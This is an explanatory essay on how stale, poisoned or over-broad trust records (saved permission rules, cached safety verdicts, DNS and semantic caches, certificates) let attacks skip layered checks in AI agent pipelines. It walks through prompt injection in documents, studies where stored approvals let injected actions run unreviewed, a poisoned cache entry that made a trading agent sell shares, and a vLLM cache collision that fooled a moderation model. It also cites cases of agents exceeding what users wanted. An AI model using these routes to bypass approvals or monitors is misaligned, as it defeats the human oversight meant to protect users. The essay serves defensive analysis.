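# How Stale or Poisoned Trust Records Defeat Layered Safety Checks in Agent Pipelines

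## What a trust record is and how it switches off later checks

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task, for example by opening files, running commands, fetching web pages or sending messages. Models make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so developers add safety checks. An *agent pipeline* is the sequence of models, tools and checks that turns a request into actions. *Layered checks* are safety checks in series, each meant to catch what the others miss.

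When a person approves a command or a classifier passes a prompt, most pipelines often store the result. A *trust record* is stored information that something passed as safe, which software later consults instead of running a new check. Trust records were in use long before agents. For example, a DNS cache stores the network address for a website's name, and a certificate serves as proof of a site's identity for a fixed period. Agent pipelines have added lists of approved tools, permitted commands and allowed domains, along with reputation scores and stored memories.

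A trust record saves work by letting the pipeline skip a later check. If the record is wrong, the pipeline skips a check that would have caught the problem. If several checks rely on the same record, none of them catches it.

### One request, five stages

Suppose an employee asks an agent in a company's accounts office to read this month's supplier invoices and enter the totals in the accounting system. First, an input detector reads the request and the invoices. (A *detector* classifies input or actions as harmful or harmless.) The model then chooses which tools to call. A permission check decides whether each call may run, an outbound filter checks where any data would go, and a person approves anything the earlier stages left undecided.

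The invoices are the risky part because they can carry a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions planted in data that an agent reads and then follows. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker controls the input itself, from an indirect form, in which the planted text arrives in a document, a search result or a tool's response. A doctored invoice would be the indirect form. It can work because models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker embedded in what they read (Model Context Protocol blog, March 2026).

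The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A tool provider runs a server that publishes a list of tools with a description of each, and a client inside the AI application fetches the list for the model. The accounting system in the example could be such a server. MCP is very widely used. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month.

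Each of the five stages can keep or create a trust record. For example, NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for putting checks around a model, can store the verdicts of its detectors for unsafe content, off-topic requests and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). According to NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache*, the library tidies the white space in a prompt, hashes it (computes a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes) and looks for that hash among the stored ones. If it finds a match, it returns the old verdict without calling the detector.

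The tool list is a record for the model. The 2026 version of the standard lets a client keep its copy of the list until a time limit set by the server expires, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Entries can also carry labels, such as "read-only", which may lead a client to skip the confirmation dialog, although the server's operator writes the label and can lie. Under the standard, clients should distrust labels from untrusted servers, but the maintainers concede that most clients trust any server the user has installed and draw no further distinctions.

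Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has records at the next two stages. When it asks permission to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the program then saves a rule in the project's settings that applies in every later session in that project. An approval to edit files lapses when the session ends. For outgoing connections, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a classifier that judges a network host and port once, with the program reusing the verdict for further connections.

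The person who reviews calls at the last stage also creates trust records for the earlier stages. An employee who reviews one call to the accounting tool and picks "don't ask again" will not see later calls to it.

### How a lookup replaces a check

A trust record switches off later checks mostly because it is applied before them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, but each action is decided by the first step that matches it. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first. Read-only actions and edits inside the working folder then pass automatically, with a few exceptions, and the classifier reviews the rest. An action that matches an allow rule therefore usually runs without review by the classifier or a person.

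Anthropic has closed part of this gap. When a session enters auto mode, the program sets aside the broadest allow rules, which effectively permit any code to run, but keeps narrow rules in force. Writes to protected paths go to the classifier even when an allow rule matches.

A record can also weaken a check that still runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but then treated an earlier sign of consent, such as the user's approval of something similar, as covering the action. The percentage is rough because it rests on only 52 cases, but the pattern matters more here because no rule had required the classifier to let these actions through.

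### Why systems keep them

Safety checks take time and money. According to NVIDIA's *KV Cache Reuse for NemoGuard NIM*, the main model cannot begin its answer until every input check has finished. Each call to Claude Code's classifier sends part of the conversation to a second model, and customers on some plans pay for that call. The layers are still worth having because they catch more violations. In NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, the first layer added about half a second and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%, and further layers raised it toward 99%. An operator who wants to keep the layers will therefore look for ways to run them less often.

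Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a real owner would. Still, asking every time clearly wears users out, which is a reasonable argument for remembering some answers.

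The opposing argument comes from the old security principle of complete mediation, which calls for a check on every access. The practical objection to stored results is that when a permission changes, someone has to find and update every place that stored the old result.

### Stale, poisoned and over-broad

Suppose a warehouse keeps a list of people who may collect parcels. If a driver has left the courier firm but is still on the list, his entry is a *stale record*, which was correct when written but no longer is. If a thief adds a name, that entry is a *poisoned record*, which was false from the start because an attacker wrote or shaped it. If the day clerk drew up the list for small parcels but the night shift lets anyone on it take a pallet, the night shift is using an *over-broad record*, which covers more than anyone checked.

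These problems need different remedies. Promptly removing old names deals with the departed driver. It doesn't help with the thief, whose entry may be only an hour old, or with the pallets, since every name on that list may be valid.

Stale records are a case of a familiar bug, the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, in which a thing can change after it is checked but before it is used. The gap may last milliseconds in ordinary programs, but a saved approval can stretch it to months. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, notes that researchers study this gap and the threats to MCP separately, although both depend on whether a validated state still holds. The survey also describes "lingering authority", a permission granted for one subtask that stays valid after the subtask ends.

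### Binding, scope, expiry and revocation

Four properties determine how a trust record can go wrong. The first is its *binding*, which is what the record attaches to, such as a name, a folder, a domain or the exact content. NVIDIA's cache binds a verdict to the exact prompt. Claude Code's network verdict binds to a host and port, regardless of what is sent over the connection. A saved command rule binds to the text of the command, so a rule that allows a project's test command also allows whatever the test script contains when it runs.

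Binding a verdict to exact content is the tightest of these, but the hash identifies only the prompt, not the detector that judged it. If an operator put a better detector behind the same cache, the old verdicts would presumably stay until the library restarted or needed the space. To free space, the library discards the least-used entries first, so a wrong verdict in frequent use would be among the last removed.

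*Scope* is the set of actions, data, users and tasks that a record covers. In Claude Code, a rule can cover one git subcommand for viewing a project's history or, if the wildcard comes one word earlier, every git command. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how eight coding agents store approvals. For four agents with reusable allow rules, they then measured the share of actions that would originally have needed approval but ran without it after a series of harmless tasks. Goose stores approvals by tool name, and its share was 100% after a single task. Gemini CLI stores the root of a command, and its share rose from 12% after one task to 84% after 64. Codex matches the opening words of a command and OpenCode matches the exact command, and they ended at 12% and 11%. These similar results suggest that the overlap between old and new tasks matters as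 well as the precision of the rule.

*Expiry* is the point at which a record stops counting without anyone having to act. It can be set by a date or an event. Claude Code, for example, reuses permission for a network host only until new content enters the conversation, which is sensible because planted instructions arrive in new content. How long a record should last depends on what it covers.

*Revocation* means withdrawing a record before it expires, and it works only if those who rely on the record find out. Claude Code drops every cached network verdict at once when its permission mode or rules change, which is easy because one program holds both the rules and the verdicts. Revocation has worked badly for certificates, where millions of strangers hold copies.

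When a system cannot find out whether a record still holds, or cannot complete a check, it can either accept (*fail-soft*) or refuse (*fail-hard*). Claude Code's auto mode fails hard by denying the action when the classifier returns no verdict.

### The arithmetic of skipped checks

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of harmful inputs, and any one of them can block. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now add a trust record that skips all three, and suppose that 1% of traffic matches it, harmful inputs as often as any others. The matching 1% goes straight through, and the other 99% faces the checks as before:

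0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

About 1.1% of harmful inputs now get through, eleven times as many as before, and roughly nine in ten of those get through because they matched the record. Even a record that matched only one harmful input in a thousand would double the original rate.

An average over traffic is the wrong way to measure the risk from an attacker, though, because someone who learns what the record matches and can shape an input to fit it gets past the checks every time. The effect depends heavily on how many checks the record lets an input skip.

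| Checks skipped on a match | Harmful inputs let through if 1% match | Let through if the attacker can always match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 0.109% | 1% |
| Two | 0.199% | 10% |
| All three | 1.099% | 100% |

A trust record that skips one check improves the odds tenfold for an attacker who can match it, but it hardly changes the overall leak rate. A team that watches only that rate might never notice the record.

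Real checks are rarely independent. If all three missed the same 10% of inputs, 10% would get through with no record involved, and the overlap would be a bigger problem than the record. Designers can make checks more independent. For example, Claude Code's action classifier never receives tool output, so planted text that has misled the main model cannot reach the classifier that way. It also may not be true that any one check can block an action. In the same classifier, a slower second stage can clear what the fast first stage flagged. On those 52 real actions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed the 17% given above. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

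Zhang and colleagues ran 508 prompt-injection cases against six models and measured three stages of each attack: whether the model attempted the harmful action, whether the action ran without asking the user, and whether it then achieved its aim. With no stored approvals, GPT-4.1 attempted the action in 37% of cases, and none ran without asking the user. With approvals stored from 64 harmless tasks, it attempted the action in 41% of cases. Of those attempts, 99.5% ran without asking the user, and 69% of the actions that ran succeeded, giving an overall success rate of 28%. The model's attempt rate had barely changed; the attacks succeeded because the stored approvals let the actions run without review. Two of the six models stayed at or near zero throughout because they almost never attempted the action, so a bypassed check does not by itself make an attack succeed. The starting figure of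 zero also assumes that users reject every harmful request, since the researchers counted any attack that reached a user prompt as stopped.

### When every check reads the same record

Suppose the three-check pipeline gains a fourth check, also with a 10% miss rate, that skips any input that matches the same trust record. The leak falls only from 1.099% to 1.01%. Adding more checks of this kind can't bring it below 1%, because matching inputs skip them all. If the fourth check instead ignores the record and runs the same detector on every input, the leak falls to 0.11%, and an attacker who can always match the record gets through one time in ten instead of every time.

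Safin and colleagues tested a case like this in a pipeline of four agents, where one agent's approval allowed another to act. The pipeline had two safeguards, a cryptographic signature on the approval and a separate policy check that decided whether to permit an action based on the action requested. A signature can establish *provenance*, the record of who or what produced a piece of content, but an attacker who held the signing key could produce a valid signature. Against that attacker, the signature made no difference, and every forged approval led to execution, as in the undefended pipeline. The policy check alone stopped the unsafe actions, because it never relied on the approval.

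Counting a pipeline's checks is therefore a poor way to judge its safety unless someone has also traced what each check reads. Such tracing seems uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 72 of the 435 works in its corpus dealt with authority, meaning whether a current and properly limited permission backs a stored item that influences an action.

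## Cache poisoning in DNS and on the web

Cached DNS answers are a kind of trust record that almost every program on the internet relies on. DNS, the Domain Name System, translates a website's name into a numerical address. A computer normally sends its lookups to a *resolver*, a server that an internet provider, an employer or a public service runs for many users. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the domain's *authoritative* servers, which the domain's owner controls, and caches the reply. The reply includes a *time-to-live* (TTL), the number of seconds the resolver may reuse it.

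Suppose a bank sets a TTL of one day. A resolver sends the first customer's lookup in the morning to the bank's servers, then gives everyone else the stored copy until the next morning. If the first reply was forged, they all get the forged address. The resolver checks a reply only when it arrives. The forger also chooses the TTL, so a false record can stay cached longer than the real one would, up to the resolver's maximum.

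Other safety checks depend on DNS. Many sites reset forgotten passwords by email, and mail servers use DNS to look up where to deliver the message. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, use DNS to confirm that an applicant controls a domain. An attacker who poisons the resolver behind one of these checks may be able to pass it.

### Kaminsky's attack and its odds

Most DNS messages travel unencrypted in single packets, and a sender can put a false return address on a packet. In 2008 a resolver's main protection against forgeries was a 16-bit identifier, a random number that it put in each query and checked for in the reply. An attacker who couldn't see the query had to guess which of the 65,536 possible values it contained, but could send many guesses before the real reply arrived.

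With 100 forged replies per race, the attacker wins with probability 100/65,536, or about 0.15%. Security specialists thought that the TTL kept the number of tries low, because after a lost race the genuine reply went into the cache and the attacker had to wait for it to expire. With a TTL of one day, an attacker would have needed 454 days to reach a 50% chance of success.

Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, showed that an attacker could keep trying to poison a resolver's cache without waiting for a bank's cached address to expire. The attacker could make the resolver look up invented names within the bank's domain. None of those names was in the cache, so each lookup immediately started a new race between the forged reply and the real one. A DNS reply can also carry extra records naming the servers responsible for the domain, and resolvers accepted such records if they concerned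 that domain. A forged reply about an invented name could therefore redirect lookups for the whole domain.

The chance of winning at least one of 1,000 races is:

1 − (1 − 100/65,536)^1,000 ≈ 0.78

If a race takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 races take less than two minutes.

Kaminsky privately told the makers of DNS software, and they released a coordinated fix in July 2008. Many resolvers had been sending every query from the same *port*, a 16-bit number that directs a packet to the right program on a machine. The fix made resolvers choose a random port for each query. A reply must reach the port that sent the query, so the attacker now had to guess both numbers. Randomizing the port adds at most 16 bits to the guess, and slightly less in practice because resolvers leave some ports unused.

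| | Random identifier only | Random identifier and port |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Chance of winning one race | 0.15% | 0.0000023% |
| Chance of winning at least one of 1,000 races | 78% | 0.0023% |
| Races needed for even odds | 454 | 30 million |

An attacker running ten races a second now needs about five weeks of continuous attack, instead of 45 seconds, for an even chance of success. But the resolver still accepts the first reply with the right numbers, so the protection depends on how random those numbers are.

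### How the randomness weakened

In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Riverside and Tsinghua University published SAD DNS, an attack that finds a DNS query's source port separately from its transaction identifier. A computer sends an error message when a packet reaches a closed port, and Linux capped the total number of these messages it sent per second across all recipients. By testing whether the cap had been reached, an attacker could infer which ports were open. Finding the port and then the identifier takes at most about 131,000 guesses (65,536 for each), while guessing both at once could take 4.3 billion. Linux developers responded by making the cap vary unpredictably.

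Two more flaws, both in BIND, became public in October 2025. *Cache poisoning vulnerabilities found in 2 DNS resolving apps* (Goodin, 2025) describes BIND as the most widely used software for resolving domain names. ISC, which makes BIND, reports in its advisory *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) that a weak random number generator sometimes let an attacker predict both the port and the identifier. If prediction narrowed the possibilities to 1,000, for example, an attacker sending 100 forgeries would win one race in ten.

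ISC's *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) describes the other flaw: BIND was too lenient about which records it accepted from a reply, so an attacker could insert forged data into the cache. Kaminsky's attack had also depended on extra records. ISC released corrected versions, but a working demonstration of the flaw was public within a week, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ISC BIND security advisory (AV25-693)* (2025).

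### Signing the record itself

With DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, a domain's owner signs its records with a private key, and the resolver checks the signature with the matching public key. The level above the domain publishes a fingerprint of the public key in a DS record to show that the key is genuine. For a bank's .com address, .com publishes the fingerprint of the bank's key, and the root of DNS publishes the fingerprint of .com's key. An attacker who guesses the port and the identifier still can't produce a valid signature.

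DNSSEC adoption is low after twenty years. In 2025, 36% of users had resolvers that check signatures (validation), and 7% of domains had a signed link from the level above (secure delegation), according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), a guest post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry. The registry estimates validation by counting users who cannot reach a name with a deliberately invalid signature, as described in APNIC's *How we measure* (2023). CircleID, an internet-infrastructure site, points out that the validation rate mostly reflects internet providers' choice of resolver, while the secure delegation rate reflects what domain owners have chosen.

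A lookup is protected only if the resolver validates signatures and the domain has signed its records. If the rates of validation and signing were unrelated, a random user looking up a random domain would be protected about 2.5% of the time. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since several European countries have high rates of both.

One reason for the slow progress is that if an owner publishes the wrong DNSSEC key, validating resolvers reject the domain's records and their users can't reach the site. Because resolvers also cache DS records, the outage can last until the bad one expires. New guidelines recommend setting the TTL to 5 to 15 minutes after any change to a DS record, then restoring the normal value a few days later. They also describe how to automate key changes, but .com and other generic domains need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, to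 use that automation. According to APNIC, .com alone has 159.4 million domains, 42% of the world's total.

### Web caches and unkeyed inputs

A *web cache* stores pages so that a site's server doesn't have to build them for every visitor. It files each page under a *cache key* computed from parts of the request. When a later request produces the same key, the cache returns the stored page.

James Kettle's *Practical Web Cache Poisoning* (2018) showed how to take over popular websites using parts of a request that the cache key leaves out. His follow-up for PortSwigger, *Web Cache Entanglement*, gives an example in which the key contains the protocol, the type of request, the site's name and the page's address, but not the visitor's language cookie, the browser type or a header that can name a different host. Kettle calls the omitted parts *unkeyed* components.

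Even without an attacker, if the server uses a cookie to choose the page's language and the cache ignores that cookie, the cache may send a Polish visitor's page to an English visitor. The host header is more dangerous because some sites use it to build the addresses from which a page loads its scripts. An attacker can put their own server's address in that header and receive a page that loads the attacker's script. The cache then stores that page under the ordinary key and serves it to everyone who visits.

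A signature like DNSSEC's would not help here, because the real site produced the harmful page and would have signed it. The problem is that the site made the page for one request, and the cache reused it for every request that looked the same without the header. Developers can fix this by adding the header to the cache key or by making the site ignore it. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-001* (2019), from the EU institutions' security response team, recommends turning caching off where possible and otherwise caching only static responses. An approval attached to a tool's name has a similar gap if the tool can change while the name stays the same.

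### Semantic caches

Some language-model services reuse whole answers between users. People rarely word a question identically, so a *semantic cache* matches questions by meaning. It converts each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts. It then compares embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. If the similarity to a stored question exceeds a threshold, often about 0.8, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer such caches to cloud customers.

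*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weakness is inherent in the design of a semantic cache. A cryptographic hash makes it hard to find two inputs with the same key, but a semantic cache has to match different wordings to save money. The looser the matching, the easier it is for an attacker to write a question that collides with someone else's.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, tested how easily an ordinary customer could do this. In each trial they picked a target question at random, along with 1,000 other cached questions, and tried to plant a false answer by sending normal queries. They succeeded in 82% of trials on Amazon's service, 89% on Microsoft's and 87% on Alibaba's. In a smaller test on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, 95.7% of paraphrases of the target question also returned the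 planted answer. The attack kept working until the similarity threshold passed 0.95, and a cache that strict would find few matches.

An agent's cache can store an answer that includes an action. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a trading agent with a semantic cache and planted an entry whose answer included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked a harmless question about market news, the agent retrieved the planted entry and placed the order from that user's account. A safety check inside the model could not have stopped this, because the agent used the stored response without calling the model.

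Giving each user a separate cache would prevent one user from poisoning another's answers. It would also remove most of the savings from caching, since a single user rarely asks the same thing twice.

Semantic caches also return wrong answers when nobody attacks them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a similarity threshold of 0.90. By the benchmark's labels, 84.2% of the matches paired questions that were not equivalent. Adjusting the threshold can't fully solve this, because if an unsuitable question scores higher than a suitable one, any threshold that admits the suitable question also admits the unsuitable one.

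The same researchers propose a defence based on how an attacker has to write the stored question. It must contain a rewording of the target question, to get a match, and extra text that makes the model give the false answer. If the cache deletes the extra text, what remains should resemble the victim's question more closely than the full version did. Deleting part of an honest paraphrase usually has the opposite effect. They call the largest improvement the *deletion gain*:

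DG(k, q) = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

Here k is the stored question, q is the new one, s is a shortened version of k, and E gives the embedding. A phrase such as "please answer briefly" can also produce a positive gain, so a second test checks for signs that the deleted text influenced the stored answer. The cache rejects a match only if both tests flag it. At a setting meant to reject 5% of valid matches, the defence blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack. An attacker who optimised directly against the deletion test succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7% with no defence.

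*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, using similarity only to find a candidate answer. Its system, SafeCache, then lists the conditions that made the stored answer safe, such as whom it concerns and what the user had permission to do, and compares each with the new request. SafeCache averages the mismatches into a risk score, but an average can hide a serious conflict. If nine conditions match and the tenth, the user's permission, doesn't match at all, the average mismatch is only 0.1. A separate rule therefore forbids direct reuse whenever SafeCache finds an explicit contradiction.

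### Caches of safety verdicts

Those studies deal with cached answers. Reusing safety verdicts for similar requests would be a worse problem, since a harmful request would only need to resemble an approved one. NVIDIA's verdict cache avoids this by matching exact prompts. Other designs are closer to this risk. *SafeHarbor* (2026), a guardrail for agents, scores each query by its similarity to a database of harmless ones and has a fast path for those it rates as safe with high confidence. *AgentTrust* (2026), which judges agents' tool calls, can reuse an earlier verdict from the same session when the context matches.

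In *AgentTrust*, a paper on the second version of that system, Yang (2026) tested a cache that reused verdicts from similar past actions. It was about 58% accurate, and accepting only the closest matches did not make it reliable, because harmful and harmless actions can look almost the same. Sending usage statistics to the company's server, for example, may differ from sending stolen data to an attacker's only in the destination. Yang instead gave past verdicts to the judging model as examples, so that it still assessed each new action. When the system stored only verdicts that two judges agreed on, accuracy on these hard cases rose from 70% to 84%.

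Yang's test of the cache measured ordinary errors. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing an attack on a cached safety check. It examines vLLM, a popular program for running language models. vLLM's image cache computed a key from the pixel data but left out details such as the image's dimensions, so two images that looked different could share a key. If a harmful image shared a key with a harmless one already in the cache, a moderation model given the harmful image would receive the stored data for the harmless one, and the check would run normally on the wrong image. The omitted details are an example of Kettle's unkeyed input. vLLM's developers have since adopted fixes that the researchers proposed.

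Nobody appears to have published an attack on a similarity-matched cache of safety verdicts. There is little reason to expect such a cache to resist attack, given how easily the answer caches were compromised.

### Writing the record again

Alibaba's semantic cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default. Wu, Wang and colleagues got past this limit by waiting for the old entry to expire and then sending their query. Keeping a poisoned answer in place all day would take about 8,640 queries, one for each expiry.

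Attackers can time cache poisoning around a predictable expiry. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that several chat services put the date in the standing instructions they give the model, so the cached version of those instructions changes every midnight. An attacker who gets a colliding entry into the cache just before the change could affect every user for the next 24 hours.

If an attacker gets one try at each expiry and succeeds one time in ten, users will receive the poisoned answer about a tenth of the time, whether entries last ten seconds or a day. Shorter expiry only makes the poisoned periods shorter and more frequent. It is much more useful against an honest mistake, such as a wrong DS record, because nobody is trying to put the mistake back. Preventing an attacker from poisoning the cache again requires changing what the cache accepts or what it includes in the cache key.

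## Why certificate revocation failed and lifetimes shrank

A poisoned DNS answer can send a bank's customer to an attacker's server, but the browser has another check that should catch this. Before loading an HTTPS page, it uses TLS (Transport Layer Security) to verify that the server belongs to the domain in the address. This check relies on a *TLS certificate*, a trust record that may be months old. If the attacker has the private key for a stale certificate, the browser accepts the attacker's server as the bank's.

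### What a certificate asserts

A certificate binds a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority signs it after the applicant shows control of the domain, usually by placing a random value on the website or in its DNS records. The server keeps the matching private key and proves to each browser that it holds that key. The browser checks the authority's signature and the certificate's dates, but nobody rechecks who controls the domain.

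*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a certificate as a cached record whose lifetime works like a DNS time-to-live. It examines three kinds of events that leave an outsider with a working key for someone else's domain.

The simplest reason to revoke a certificate is theft of its private key. In late 2021, a breach at GoDaddy, which hosts websites and issues certificates, affected 1.2 million customers and exposed the private keys of some of them.

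A domain can also change owner. Someone who gets a one-year certificate and sells the domain the next day still has a key that browsers will accept for almost a year. An attacker could do this nearly for free by registering a domain, getting a certificate and then cancelling the registration for a refund.

The third event is a change of hosting provider. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company that serves their pages from many locations, and let it obtain the certificate and hold the private key. If the site moves to a competitor, the old provider still has that key. Selling a domain or switching providers is routine, and the certificates were legitimate when issued, so nothing looks wrong in the public logs of new certificates.

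An attacker who poisons DNS may also be able to obtain a false certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets rules against this. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* require authorities to confirm their results from several points on the network (since March 2025) and to validate DNSSEC signatures where a domain has them (since March 2026).

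### Lists, online checks and stapling

An owner who discovers that their key was stolen can ask the authority to revoke the certificate. News of the revocation then has to reach browsers, and engineers have tried several ways to deliver it.

A *certificate revocation list* (CRL) is a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates an authority has withdrawn. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, authorities publish about 3,000 active CRLs, totaling 300 MB. A browser would have to download them repeatedly to keep a full copy current, and no browser does that every day.

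With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead asks the authority about one certificate and receives a signed answer, typically valid for a few days. This takes far less data but delays the page. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, put the median successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second in his ImperialViolet blog post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). The query also reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting.

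With *OCSP stapling*, the website's server fetches the authority's signed answer about its own certificate and sends both to the browser, which no longer needs to contact the authority. This solves the delay and the privacy problem for honest sites. But a thief's server can leave the answer out, and a browser that doesn't require one then falls back to asking the authority.

### Why browsers accepted what they could not check

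Suppose a thief has a bank's private key and revoked certificate, and runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. A customer connects and opens the bank's site. The thief's server presents the revoked certificate, and the customer's browser sends an OCSP query to the certificate authority to check it. The query passes through the hotspot, where the thief discards it. A fail-soft browser accepts the certificate when it gets no answer.

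A stolen certificate is useful only to someone who can intercept the traffic between a user and a site, and who can therefore usually intercept the revocation check too. Langley compared the fail-soft check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check may work on 99% of connections and still fail on nearly all of those under attack.

Some attackers can redirect only the site's traffic, perhaps by hijacking its DNS records, and can't block the user's query to the authority. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains how they can still get around revocation. They can staple a "still valid" answer saved before the revocation and use it until it expires. They can also apply for a new certificate, since they control what an authority sees when it tests the domain. If the real owner gets that one revoked, they can go to another authority.

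A fail-hard browser would have stopped the thief in the café, but it would have broken many honest connections as well. The login pages of hotel Wi-Fi networks often use HTTPS while blocking access to everything else, including the authority's servers. Pages also load material from many domains, each with its own certificate. If 1% of queries failed at random and a page needed 20 of them, the share of page loads with at least one failure would be:

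1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

An outage at a large authority would take down the sites that used it, which would give attackers a good reason to flood its servers with traffic. Langley doubted that the authorities could afford to defend against such attacks.

Given those choices, fail-soft was the only practical setting for a general-purpose browser. But users still had to wait for a slow check that didn't block the attackers it was meant to stop, and by 2014 Chrome had dropped online checks in most cases.

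Fail-soft checks are more useful when the attacker isn't on the network path. Someone who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key has no control over the recipient's connection, so the recipient's computer can probably reach the authority and learn of the revocation. To defeat the check, the attacker would also have to intercept that connection, which is much harder than sending an email.

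*OCSP Must-Staple* was meant to make browsers fail hard without contacting the certificate authority. A marker in the certificate tells the browser to refuse the connection unless the server staples a current OCSP response. Few browsers supported it, and popular web servers handled stapling badly enough to risk taking sites offline, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* by Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority. Let's Encrypt stopped offering Must-Staple and turned off its OCSP service in August 2025. The CA/Browser Forum had already made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory from March 2024.

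Chrome's replacement, announced in 2012, was a short list of important revocations that Google sends to every copy of the browser. An attacker can block updates, but has to do so from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* makes the same point about any list a user has already downloaded on a trusted network. In the café example, a list downloaded at home that morning would expose the thief.

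Chrome's list covers too few revocations. Mozilla counted about 35,000 entries out of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Langley had hoped that authorities would separate urgent revocations from routine ones so that Chrome could list all the urgent ones, but that mostly didn't happen. About half of revocations still give no reason. The approach suits emergencies that browser makers know about, such as the weak certificates from the authority eMudhra that major browsers blocked in October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*). If a small shop's key is stolen, its certificate is much less likely to be listed.

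### Counting stale certificates

Ma and colleagues estimated how often outsiders end up with working keys. They compared other records with five billion certificates from Certificate Transparency logs, which publicly list the certificates that authorities issue.

To find stolen keys, the researchers downloaded certificate authorities' revocation lists daily for six months and picked out the entries that gave key compromise as the reason. To find changes of owner, they searched .com and .net registration records for domains that someone had re-registered while an older certificate was still valid. This misses direct sales, because the creation date changes only when a registration lapses and the domain becomes available again. To find changes of provider, they scanned DNS records daily for three months in 2022 for domains that had left Cloudflare. It is the largest content delivery network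 by number of customers, and its certificates are easy to recognise.

The study's headline figure is more than 15,000 newly affected domains a day, but its separate daily rates add up to about 9,300 registered domains, or 22,400 if subdomains count separately. These sums are rough because the rates come from different years. Domains leaving Cloudflare make up 83% of the 9,300. The true total is probably higher, since at least eleven other networks also manage certificates for their customers and the study couldn't identify those certificates.

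These are opportunities for impersonation, and the researchers had no data on how often anyone used them. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owner, about 1% were linked to malware or phishing while the previous owner still held a valid certificate. Cloudflare's leftover keys are a more remote danger, because someone would have to misuse or steal them.

The researchers then shortened every longer certificate in their data to 90 days and measured the effect. (The maximum at the time was 398 days.)

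| Cause | New stale certificates a day | Median time stale | Fewer stale certificates with a 90-day limit | Less stale time with a 90-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | 493 | 398 days | 1% | 75% |
| New domain owner | 2,593 | 90 days | up to 56% | 87% |
| Departure from Cloudflare | 9,495 | 300 days | up to 49.5% | 75% |

The time for which outsiders hold valid keys falls by at least 75% in each case, but the number of stale certificates falls much less. If a thief copies a key on the fifth day of a certificate's life, the certificate goes stale whether it lasts 398 days or 90, so the count doesn't change, but the thief can use it for 85 days instead of 393. A shorter limit prevents a stale certificate only if the certificate expires before the event that would have made it stale. About 56% of the ownership changes came more than 90 days after issue, compared with 1% of the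 recorded key thefts.

The estimates of certificates avoided are upper limits because they assume that nobody would have renewed the shorter certificates. Automatic renewal makes that doubtful. An owner planning to sell a domain would probably not renew by hand, but software may renew the certificate a week before the sale.

### The 47-day limit

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with the votes of 25 certificate authorities and all four participating browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla). Five authorities abstained and nobody voted against it. The Forum's first rules had allowed lifetimes of 60 months.

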